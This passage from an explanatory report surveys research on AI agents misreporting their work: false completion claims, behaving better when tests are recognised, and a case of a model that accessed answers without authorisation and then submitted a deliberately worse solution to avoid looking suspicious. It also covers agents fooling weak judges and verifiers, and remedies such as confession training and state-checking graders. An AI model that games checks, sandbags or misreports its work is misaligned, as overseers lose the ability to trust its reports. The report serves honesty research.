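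According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, however, if its card and the Opus 4.8 card used the same test.

A related test checks whether a model notices that a calculation is questionable but reports the results anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never did this. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

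These tests cover only part of the problem, because the model summarises a record written in advance. It has no failed work of its own to defend, and the whole record is in its context window. After a run of several hours, an agent's context window may no longer contain the evidence of a failure. In *BABA-Bench*, agents reported on their own work, and 12% of Opus 5's clear claims of completion were false.

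A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Fu cites a Redwood Research analysis estimating that 25% to 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement on certain alignment tests came from the model recognising the tests. This range is too wide to use for correcting the scores, but it is a reason to discount them.

Short tests can also miss rare failures. *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Højmark and colleagues describe one case from the card in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A checker looking only for implausibly good results would have missed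 it.

In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same harness, which is another reason not to assume steady progress across developers.

### Rewarding confessions separately

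Rewarding only success can encourage agents to falsely claim it, but rewarding them for admitting failure can bring back early quitting. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes scoring the work and the report separately to avoid this trade-off.

After the model gives its answer, the developer asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a shortcut can raise this score and never changes the reward for the answer.

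In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which it broke no instruction. If it broke an instruction in half of all cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed about 9% of its violations.

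OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learnt to fool the judge with its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more honest over the same period, even though the judge that scored them was just as weak. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that passes the judge.

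*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that honesty is probably the easiest option for models in confessions today but doubts that this will last. As models get better at predicting which false statements will go undetected, a confession that nothing is wrong may become as hard to check as the work itself. The experiment with a weak judge doesn't resolve this doubt, because it shows only what was easiest for one model in small-scale training.

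Confessions would help most with early quitting when an agent knows its work is incomplete. Confession training would give an agent that built three of ten features a reason to list the seven it left out, but no reason to build them, because its reward for the work would stay the same. The training also doesn't help much with honest mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, such as not realising that something had gone wrong. Such confusion is also a likely cause of many false claims in *BABA-Bench*.

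Even with separate rewards, training the confession could affect the answer, and vice versa, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches off while the model does its main work. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does the task.

### Checking a report against the run

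Developers could instead compare each claim in a report with what happened. Advani found that a second language model does this badly when it reads the record of a run. He tested five such judges with five kinds of prompt and gave them the full task specifications. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every false success above every other run. On records of AppWorld runs, they scored 0.54.

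The judges tended to trust confident closing language or a long list of actions instead of checking whether the system had changed as claimed. Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. Advani recommends them for choosing which runs to examine more closely. They would make poor training rewards, because an agent could learn to avoid the words they detect while still making false claims.

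A false report of success is easier to catch when a program inspects the final state. *BABA-Bench* requires agents to link each claim in their closing handoff to evidence, and its grader has a record of which outcomes they reached. A training system built this way could penalise a claim of completion whenever the record contradicts it. But the benchmark does not grade every statement, and nobody has yet reported training an agent on it.

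Developers need some independent audits where no program can check every claim. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that average reward can rise while correctness falls, and that even a complete record of training rewards and answers does not help detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. It proposes checking a sample of answers separately and using the results to correct training. In simple one-step decision problems, this reduced gaming and raised correctness.

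The size of the rewards matters too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that can either attempt an answer with a proof that a checker verifies, or give a verdict that nobody checks. Let r be the reward for a verified proof, p the chance that the model can produce one, and b the reward for the unchecked verdict. After an initial period, training favours honesty if:

p × r ÷ b > 1

With r = 1 and b = 0.3, a model learns to bluff if it can prove its answer 20% of the time and to be honest if it can do so 40% of the time. An agent would face a similar choice if its developer rewarded unchecked claims that a task is impossible.

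With checking, some training runs that began slightly below this threshold still ended with an honest model, because the model got better at producing proofs. When the researchers replaced the check with random rewards of the same average size, no run that began below the threshold ended with an honest model. They therefore suggest starting with generous rewards for verified answers and reducing them later.

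An instruction can sometimes help without any training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents in the data-entry task to skip any job they could not do. The share that invented an answer fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The approach worked less well on coding problems with a faulty test, where some models still wrote code that passed the test even though they could withdraw.

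### Long tasks and long training

None of these studies separates the effect of multi-hour tasks from that of reinforcement learning in general. Højmark and colleagues compare early and late points in a long training run but mostly test short programming tasks. Helff and colleagues have models answer puzzles in a single output, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say their settings do not cover long coding tasks. *BABA-Bench* uses longer tasks but tests finished models.

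Task length could still matter. On *BABA-Bench*, agents broke a rule in 11% of successful runs on light cases and 45% of those on hard ones, which generally take more steps. Helff and colleagues also found more shortcuts on harder puzzles, even though those puzzles did not take hours, so difficulty alone might explain both results.

Researchers could separate the causes by training four copies of one model, two on tasks that take minutes and two on tasks that take hours. In each pair, one copy would train with a weak verifier and the other with a strict one. All four would then attempt the same short and long tasks, and a program would compare each copy's closing claim about its work with the final state. If training on long tasks led to more false claims even with the strict verifier, task length would be a cause in its own right. If it did so only with the weak verifier, developers could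 keep the long tasks and focus on fixing the verifier.
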